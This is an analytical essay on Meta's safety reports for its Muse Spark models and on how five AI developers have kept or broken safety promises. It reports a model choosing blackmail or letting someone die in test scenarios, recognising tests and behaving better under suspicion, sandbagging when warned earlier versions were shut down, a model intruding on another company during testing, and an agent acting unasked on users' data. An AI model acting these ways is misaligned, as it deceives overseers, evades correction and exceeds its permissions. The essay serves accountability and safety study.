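Muse Spark came closest to failing on the Agentic Misalignment test, where it took a harmful action, such as blackmail or letting someone die, in 47.7 per cent of runs. That is below the limit by the equivalent of about 5 of the test's 234 scenarios. Meta's uncertainty range is 42.8 to 52.5 per cent, so the true rate could be above the limit.

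Meta said the risk did not yet apply because Muse Spark could not act as an independent agent inside the Meta AI assistant. It also said the scenarios are unrealistic because they leave the model no ethical way to protect the goal it was given. Both points are fair, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions in the same scenarios.

Meta published these limits on 7 April, the day before launch. It had been testing Muse Spark throughout training, so it very probably knew the approximate scores by then. There is no evidence that Meta chose 50 per cent to fit a result of about 48, but a company can't show much restraint by publishing a limit after seeing the result. Both misconduct limits are also close to the scores of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the weakest model in Meta's comparison on those tests. Gemini would have narrowly failed on Agentic Misalignment, with 51.4 per cent, and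 narrowly passed on MASK, with 44.1.

The limits may not have applied to Muse Spark, because the misconduct scores count only once a model reaches certain levels of ability. Muse Spark solved 42.9 per cent of software tasks that would take a person more than an hour, which Meta considered too low to qualify. It also struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing its main job noticeably worse. But it did show a third ability on the framework's list. It could follow instructions to do badly on dangerous subjects and normally on everything else.

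Muse Spark 1.1 is better evidence of whether Meta keeps to its limits, because the limits had been public for three months by July. Its rate of harmful actions fell to 1.1 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.6 per cent in July, almost the same as in April, so the test hadn't become easier.

Meta's April and July jailbreak rates are not directly comparable, because Meta evidently changed something about its main jailbreak test between the two reports. The original Muse Spark's rate was 44.6 per cent in the April report but 25.2 per cent in the July one, and Gemini's fell from 81.7 to 51.0 per cent. In July, jailbreaks succeeded against Muse Spark 1.1 only 0.5 per cent of the time. It was still much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, but comparing its rate with the original model's April figure would exaggerate the improvement.

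### The rule on hacking

According to Meta, Muse Spark solved 79 per cent of one set of simple hacking challenges and 86.4 per cent of another, given ten attempts at each. Both averages are above the 75 per cent trigger for harder tests, so at least one category must have passed it.

Meta then did roughly what it had promised. It brought in Irregular, a security company, to test Muse Spark on private challenges. The model solved 19 of the 27 challenges that required a single skill, such as installing hidden software, but completed none of the ten scenarios that required breaking into a network and moving from machine to machine. Meta therefore rated the risk moderate. The 19 successes still warrant some caution because, as Meta acknowledged, a human attacker could use the model for individual steps and do the rest by hand.

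Muse Spark 1.1 was considerably better at the simple challenges, solving 92.9 per cent of the first set on a single attempt, up from 65.4 per cent. It still succeeded in only 0.5 per cent of attempts at the multi-stage scenarios. Meta decided it could no longer rule out a high hacking rating for the model without safeguards. In an adaptive test of requests for help with hacking, attackers got past Muse Spark 1.1 only 2.8 per cent of the time.

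Raising the rating counts in Meta's favour. The framework required "reliable and consistent success" on realistic attacks for a high-risk rating, and Meta could have argued from the 0.5 per cent result that the model fell well short.

### A model that recognised its tests

All these results assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found reason to doubt this. Muse Spark showed the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen in any model, meaning that it often recognised that it was being tested. Its written reasoning described scenarios as "alignment tests", named Apollo, and gave being tested as a reason to behave well.

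Meta then had another AI model read Muse Spark's reasoning during Meta's own tests of its behaviour. In an average of 10.9 per cent of runs, Muse Spark expressed at least some suspicion that it was being tested. The rate was 17.6 per cent on published tests and 1 per cent on tests Meta had kept private. Muse Spark may have learned about the published tests from its training data, or the private ones may have been more realistic.

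Meta then compared the runs in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion with those in which it did not, and reported a significant difference in behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. The total of 20 is generous to Meta because it seems to include tests in which the model never voiced suspicion. In the detailed analysis, Meta refers to 3 of 10 evaluations, and its results table lists only nine.

In all three tests, Muse Spark behaved better when it voiced suspicion. It declined to answer unanswerable questions 82 per cent of the time in those runs and 57 per cent in the others. It also invented fewer details about missing images and was better at deciding which instructions took priority. The effect on the overall scores was probably small. For example, it voiced suspicion in only 8.5 per cent of runs with unanswerable questions, which would have raised its total score on that test by about two percentage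 points.

Meta acknowledged that its comparison has limits. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the runs in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test may have differed in other ways. The published comparison also leaves out MASK and Agentic Misalignment, the two tests of misconduct for which the framework sets limits, so readers can't tell whether recognising the test improved the scores that mattered most for compliance. It is also unclear whether recognition contributed to Muse Spark 1.1's excellent result on Agentic Misalignment, which is a public test. On separate tests of how well a model understands its own situation, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 55.1 per cent, up from the original model's 29.3.

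Signs of the problem were much rarer in chemistry and biology, where the release decision was hardest. Muse Spark's output expressed suspicion in at most 2.1 per cent of runs on any ability test in those fields, and never on the refusal tests.

Meta also tested for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly to appear less dangerous. When instructed to do this, Muse Spark lowered its chemistry and biology scores by about 32 percentage points and its general knowledge score by less than one. A monitor that read its reasoning caught more than 90 per cent of the successful attempts and wrongly flagged fewer than 5 per cent of honest answers. Under the framework, this ability counts as a substantial contribution to a loss of control only if the model consistently evades such monitoring.

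The model showed some of this sandbagging without being told to. When Meta's testers told it that earlier versions had been shut down for showing too much expertise, its scores fell by nearly four points on average, and the drop was significant on two of six sets of questions. Apollo found a bigger effect, an underperformance rate of 32 per cent, when it spelled out how the results would affect deployment. In the report, Meta called its finding "emerging evidence" and wrote that it could not rule out that a model might be clever enough to make its results look credible. In the launch post, Meta had written that its evaluations "confirm" Muse Spark lacked the autonomous ability to pose such risks.

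### What the reports leave out

Meta tested early versions of Muse Spark on a small percentage of users before launch. Meta promised in the framework that a model's report "will document findings from deployments prior to the release". In its account of the trial, Meta wrote that it had carried out preliminary risk assessments and switched on chemical and biological safeguards, but it gave no findings. It promised to report incidents, test results and monitoring from such trials of future models.

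This looks like a breach, though a small one. Meta could argue that the trial began before the framework took effect, but it wrote in the report that the trial followed the framework's rules. Meta also promised that the report would include evidence from any deployment before publication. If the report first came out on 28 April, it should have covered nearly three weeks of public use.

Two other gaps matter more for safety, but neither is clearly a breach. Meta assumed that users would not have Muse Spark's weights, so it did not test what someone could make the model do by fine-tuning it maliciously. The framework allows this for a closed model. But when Wang cited biological risk as a reason to keep the weights private, the published evidence included no test of the main danger of releasing them. Meta could reasonably have thought the high-risk rating was reason enough to keep them private.

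Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help a well-funded group develop a new biological weapon, rather than copy a known one. It thought the model might pose a similar risk, but argued that such groups were less relevant to a consumer assistant and said a future deployment would trigger the full assessment. In July, Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to developers, which might have seemed an obvious trigger, but it again based its high-risk rating only on the two outcomes involving known kinds of weapon.

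Meta described Muse Spark's April deployment as "without an API", although it gave selected business partners a preview of one that month. Meta's framework classifies access for a few vetted partners as a "limited deployment", and Meta promises reports only for wider releases, so the preview may not have required a public report. But Meta based some of its reassurance on the model having no way to act on its own, and a partner with API access could have built an agent around it.

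### The open models

Muse Spark Open counts as a frontier model under Meta's definition, however much computing power Meta used to train it, because it derives from Muse Spark 1.2. That model is a stronger relative of two models that Meta rated high-risk before safeguards. Meta's commitments therefore require it to report on Muse Spark Open and run the fine-tuning tests it promised for open releases.

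Meta says Spark Open met its release criteria. To show that Meta kept its promises, a report would have to include the tests behind that claim, particularly the results after hostile fine-tuning. It is not yet clear whether Meta has published such a report.

The reports on the closed models are no substitute, because many of the safeguards they describe aren't in the weights. According to Meta, Muse Spark alone complied with 68.8 per cent of requests for help with social engineering, which here means manipulating people to defraud them, while the full Meta AI system, which adds filters, complied with at most 0.4 per cent. But the model alone complied with only 0.2 per cent of the most serious hacking requests, so not every safeguard depends on filters.

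It is harder to tell whether Meta has to report on Muse Glimmer. It is a small model, so it may be less capable than the ones Meta rated high-risk, in which case it probably falls outside the definition of a frontier model and requires no report. But if it matches the original Muse Spark in biology or hacking, Meta does have to report on it. Outsiders would need test results to tell which is true, and Meta has no duty to publish them if it decides that no report is required.

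### The model spec and internal-use reports

Meta seems to have had at least a draft of its promised model spec by April, because it wrote that it had tested Muse Spark against "an internal behavior specification". Meta set no deadline for publishing the spec, so it can't be late with the spec or the tests that depend on it.

Reports on internal use are even harder to check, because they go only to the authorities. The public would not necessarily know whether Meta has sent them on time, or at all. A public statement that Meta had filed a report, with the date, would make the promise checkable without revealing anything dangerous.

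### The August incident and a delayed launch

In August 2026, Meta disclosed that one of its models had intruded on another company during testing. Anthony Aguirre mentioned such intrusions when he criticized Zuckerberg's essay that month.

Meta's promise to update a report after a major incident may apply here. Most people would consider breaking into a real company major, but Meta does not define the word. The promise also applies only to models that already have a report. If the model was unreleased, the incident belongs in its first report, because Meta promised to include risks it observed during internal use. The reports on Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 are dated 28 April and 9 July, so neither covers the August disclosure, and it is not yet clear whether a later report does.

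A proper account of the incident would also help people judge Meta's tests. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 had almost never completed a simulated attack on a network. A real intrusion a few weeks later could mean that the target was poorly defended, that the model was a newer one, or that the simulations understated what Meta's models can do. The last would be a reason to revise the risk assessment even if the intrusion did little harm.

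ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse launch over safety and security concerns. The framework requires a delay when Meta has not validated a high-risk model's safeguards, so the policy may have caused this one. But companies delay models for many reasons, and Zuckerberg was arguing at the time that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so he had a motive to emphasise Meta's caution. Meta could support his account by stating in that model's report which test held up the launch and what changed before it went ahead.

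## How does Meta's record now compare with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI?

Of these five companies, xAI has the clearest broken promise. Meta has nothing as bad, but outsiders have been able to check most of its safety promises only since April 2026, so it has had far less chance to break one. Critics have accused all five companies of going back on promises. Some of these accusations describe real breaches, while others concern wording that the company and its critics read differently, or promises that a company withdrew before they were due.

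### Why a count of broken promises misleads

Suppose a developer called Alder has made 20 promises that outsiders can check and broken 3 of them, while another, Birch, has made 4 and broken none.

| Measure | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Promises broken | 3 | 0 |
| Share broken | 15% | 0% |
| Underlying rates that fit the record (95% interval) | 3% to 38% | 0% to 60% |

Birch does better on the raw count, but that measure puts Alder at a disadvantage because Alder made more promises. If Alder had made only four, it might well have kept them all. Dividing by the number of promises corrects for this, and Birch still does better.

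The last row shows how little four promises can prove. These calculations assume that each company has a fixed probability of breaking any given promise. A company with a 60 per cent breach rate would still keep four promises in a row about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Since 2.5 per cent is the usual cut-off for such an interval, Birch's record can't rule out any breach rate up to 60 per cent. If Birch were as unreliable as Alder, it would keep all four promises 52 per cent of the time, and it would have to keep 19 in a row before the chance of such a record fell below 5 per cent. Someone who began by thinking every breach rate equally likely for both companies should, after seeing these records, still give Birch a 40 per cent chance of being the less reliable one.

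Real promises vary in difficulty and importance, and one rushed launch can break several at once. Outsiders also have to notice a breach before it counts against a company, so a company that publishes less will tend to have a cleaner record. OpenAI and xAI each published the awkward fact behind one of the cases below.

Until April 2026 Meta's position was weaker than Birch's, because its first framework contained no promise that outsiders could have shown it had broken. The lack of proven breaches in that period is therefore not evidence of a clean record. Its current framework has about six promises that outsiders can check, and the clear results so far are two published reports and one apparent omission from the first. If those count as three tests with one failure, they are consistent with any underlying failure rate from about 1 per cent to 91 per cent.

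### How much each company has promised

As of December 2025, the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all nine of the common elements in METR's comparison. xAI's policy had six, and lacked conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, and a schedule for tests.

But this is a poor measure of how exposed each company is to failure. Meta scored nine out of nine with a framework that outsiders could not have caught it breaking. xAI covered the fewest subjects but relied more than most on numerical benchmarks, and one of its numerical promises was unusually easy for outsiders to check.

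A fairer comparison uses a promise that all five companies made. At the 2024 Seoul summit, they agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published versions in 2023, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Meta published its framework on 3 February, a week before the French summit. xAI (2025) produced only a draft that put off choosing benchmarks and setting thresholds for malicious use until a later version.

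The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks these promises, reported that month that most signatories, including Meta and xAI, had not kept every part of their commitments. Meta did meet the deadline, and it did better than xAI on this one shared test.

### A missed deadline and an exceeded limit

xAI then gave itself until 10 May 2025 to finish its framework and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. The finished version is dated 20 August, 102 days late. (Some accounts say six months, counting from the Seoul deadline.)

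According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's monitoring, xAI's August framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, the public honesty test that Meta also uses. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time.

The figure comes from xAI's own model card, where xAI wrote that it had designed the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" (quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*). That is a weak reason to ignore a limit published a week earlier, though it might justify a separate limit for coding models. Gallagher also points out that a model which acts by itself on someone's computer arguably carries more risk of loss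 of control. xAI's next notable score was 49 per cent, for Grok 4.1 Thinking. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it is presumably the share of lies, since she describes it as just below the threshold.

Meta's limit on the same test is looser, since it would allow lies in up to 60 per cent of cases if the two companies score the test alike. Meta's models lied far less often than that. Meta therefore set a weaker limit than xAI but performed much better, and counting breaches would capture only part of the difference.

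### Late and missing reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) noted that Google had joined a White House pledge in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models above a certain level of power. Google had also promised at the Seoul summit to "publicly report" its models' abilities and risks.

The card came three weeks later and ran to six pages. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". A longer report seems to have followed in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 UK lawmakers had signed an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published about the delay. They also complained that Google would not confirm whether government agencies had tested the model.

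Google rejected the charge in April, when it told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate", and again in August, when it said it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5. The Seoul wording that Nolan quotes has no deadline, so Google may have kept the letter of that promise. But the public could use the model for three weeks before Google published its account of the risks. Google had labelled the release a "preview", and a company that doesn't count previews as launches can postpone its report almost indefinitely. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, which would include public previews.

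Neither Google nor Meta promised to publish by a specific date, so if Google's delay counts as a breach, the apparent 20-day gap before Meta's report on Muse Spark should too.

OpenAI went further in 2025 and published no safety report for GPT-4.1. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This is reasonable if a report is meant to warn people about new dangers, but it also lets OpenAI decide when a report is required. Meta's own framework gives it similar discretion, which it may use soon. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) presents Muse Ember as a cheap model for work that agents repeat all day, the sort of model a developer could easily decide not to report on.

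Meta's own practices in 2025 were no better. Nolan found the Llama 4 model card about as brief as Google's, and AI safety researchers criticised Meta's card too.

### Disputes about what the promise meant

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and its first to receive a "High" rating for hacking ability. Gallagher reads OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as requiring models with this rating to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI acknowledged on page 29 of the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

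OpenAI said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model could also work independently over long periods. Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, two writers who follow the company's safety policies, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. If they are right, OpenAI broke its framework and disclosed the evidence itself. OpenAI's reading is hardly more reassuring, because it makes the safeguards depend on an ability that the company admitted it had no robust way to measure.

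Google had a similar dispute that month over Deep Think, a mode that lets Gemini reason for longer. An update on 12 February scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, up from 31.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The timing makes that plausible, but Google had not confirmed it, and the further tests may have satisfied the framework even if the public couldn't read the results.

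No independent body settles such disputes before a model is released. California's Attorney General could now take a dispute to court after release, at least if the model is large enough for the state's law to apply.

### Withdrawing a promise before it binds

Anthropic's best-known case is different. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment, but nobody quoted here shows that Anthropic had broken it.

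Two people at Anthropic explained the change publicly. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

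A company that withdraws a promise before acting against it has not broken it, and safety frameworks are supposed to change as developers learn more. But a promise to pause is valuable mainly because it holds when a company has strong reasons not to pause, so dropping it as that point approaches removes most of its value. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

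Withdrawn promises also distort the count of breaches. If Alder had rewritten its three promises the day before acting against them, it would have no breaches, though the public would be no safer. California's law probably makes such rewriting more tempting, since it penalises a developer for breaking its framework but not for openly weakening it.

Meta also withdrew a commitment when it removed "Stop development", the old framework's rule for models rated a critical risk. Muse Spark never received that rating, so by Meta's own ratings the model did not trigger the rule. Its final rating was moderate, so Meta could have launched it under the old framework.

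Meta was less candid than Anthropic. It announced the new framework on the day of the launch, called it "more rigorous" and gave almost no reasons for the changes. Anthropic's executives gave an unflattering commercial reason, which people could at least dispute. But Anthropic gave up more, because Meta's critical level was so hard to reach that its promise to stop would probably never have applied.

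Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) said that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index, published in July, grades nine developers on 37 indicators with the help of an independent panel. The reviewers did not name xAI, but METR had found no conditions for halting development in xAI's policy.

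### How soon each company reports

A report's date is one of the few things outsiders can compare directly across companies, whatever each has promised.

| Developer | Model | Launch | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Dated 28 April 2026 | 20 days, unless an earlier version existed |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | None |
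| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | None |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | Three weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 19 February 2026 | With the launch | None, or a week if Deep Think already ran on it |
| xAI | Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at launch | Not established |
| Anthropic | No pair of dates established | | | |

The dates for OpenAI come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The Grok 4 entry is based on Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (17 July 2025). The rows for Google and xAI are older than the others and are a weaker guide to what those companies do now. The timing for Anthropic is missing, but the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, the best mark of any company.

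Meta's most capable models are missing too. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) covered the protections around Muse Wonder the day after its launch. An outline of safeguards is less than a full preparedness report, and it is unclear whether Meta had published one by then.

Judging by the dates in the table, Google, OpenAI and Meta all improved, mainly between 2025 and 2026. Missing or late reports were common in 2025, but since then Muse Spark has the only long gap. The table doesn't show how good the reports were. Neither the table nor a count of broken promises would reflect a company's decision to hold back a model. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).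 Zuckerberg says Meta also delayed a Muse model over safety concerns.

### Whether the retreat from openness was a breach

Meta had stated an intention to keep releasing models openly but had never promised to publish any particular future flagship, so it did not break a promise when it closed its best model. Meta also withdrew that stated intention when it removed the sentence about open releases from its framework.

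Developers reasonably relied on what Meta's chief executive kept saying, and some of them lost out as a result. Someone could therefore object that not counting the closure as a breach lets Meta off on a technicality. But a standard loose enough to count it would also count Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge, and more easily, because that pledge was an explicit commitment with a stated condition. The same standard would probably also count against OpenAI and Google, so Meta's standing among the five would hardly change.

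Meta made the promise about openness that outsiders could test later, in August 2026, when it said it would open a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, and it kept that promise. By October people could download the weights of Muse Spark Open from four platforms, including Hugging Face and Microsoft's model catalogue, according to Letem světem Applem's *Meta představila Muse Spark Open* (2026).

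### More ways to fail

One interpretation of Meta's new commitments is that Meta now looks worse mainly because it has more ways to fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Meta has always had a 10 per cent chance of breaking any promise it makes. Going from zero to six checkable promises would raise its chance of at least one provable breach from zero to 47 per cent, even if it were just as careful as before.

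Meta also takes on more risk by running its own models for the public. Its Muse agent, an app that does tasks on people's phones and computers, has had more than 10 million downloads since September. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things the agent had done unasked, according to The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee received bank balances that were not his. Another got a reminder about a message in Signal, an encrypted app that she had not knowingly connected to the agent.

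Meta called these "isolated incidents" and said many of the apparent account mix-ups were hallucinations. It also said Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant, but one employee found that the agent had permission to read notifications on Android phones by default. None of this clearly breaks Meta's framework, which covers catastrophic risks. Still, if another company had built the same agent on downloaded weights, that company would have been held responsible for most of these problems.

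This interpretation excuses too much, because Meta's own choices exposed it to these failures. It wrote the six promises itself, hedged most of them and published them when it must already have known a good deal about the first model they would cover. Breaking a promise that it designed to be easy to keep reflects worse on a company than failing to keep a hard one. The agent's mishaps also have more to do with Meta's decision to sell agents than with its decision to keep weights private, since Meta could have run the same agent on an open model.

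### More evidence of effort

A more generous interpretation is that Meta's reports and limits show it taking more care over safety than it did in 2025. It went from a thin model card for Llama 4 to long reports that include unflattering results. The institute's grades for Meta also improved.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Information sharing, July 2026 |
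|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D | F | D | D |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth but remains well behind Google, with 1.32 points to Google's 2.01 on a scale where a C is worth 2. Meta got an F for existential safety, and Anthropic and OpenAI each got only a D+ in that category.

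Some of Meta's rise came from other companies' failures. xAI fell from fourth to seventh, which by itself would have moved Meta up a place. In the same month that Meta wrote much more about its testing, it also weakened its commitments by removing its unqualified promises about what it would do if a test went badly. A panel can grade documents more easily than conduct inside a company, so a company can improve its marks faster than its behaviour by writing better reports. But the July report on Muse Spark 1.1 is harder to dismiss as just better reporting, because it showed large improvements against limits that Meta had already published.

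### The same law for everyone

A third possibility is that Meta's standing relative to the other developers hasn't really changed, because California's law pushed every large developer to do roughly the same things. xAI, which had the weakest record on frameworks, updated its own at the end of December 2025, two days before the law took effect. In that version xAI (2025) stated that it complied with the law, and xAI (2026) replaced it with another from 30 June. Anthropic also wrote its separate compliance framework just before the law took effect. If all five companies publish frameworks and reports because they have to, Meta deserves little credit for doing so.

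The grades count against this. The same law applied to Meta, OpenAI and xAI, yet Meta's grade rose while the other two fell. That is only suggestive, because the institute measures much that the law doesn't cover, but the companies also used their freedom under the law differently. Anthropic put its detailed safety commitments in a voluntary policy and gave the state a much less detailed document, which Gallagher criticises because it means the state can't enforce the strongest commitments. Meta has a single framework, which includes numerical limits and fine-tuning tests for open models that the law did not require. Many of those limits are undemanding, and Meta can revise them. While they stand, though, California can probably hold Meta to more of its written safety commitments than it can Anthropic, even though Anthropic has the better record.
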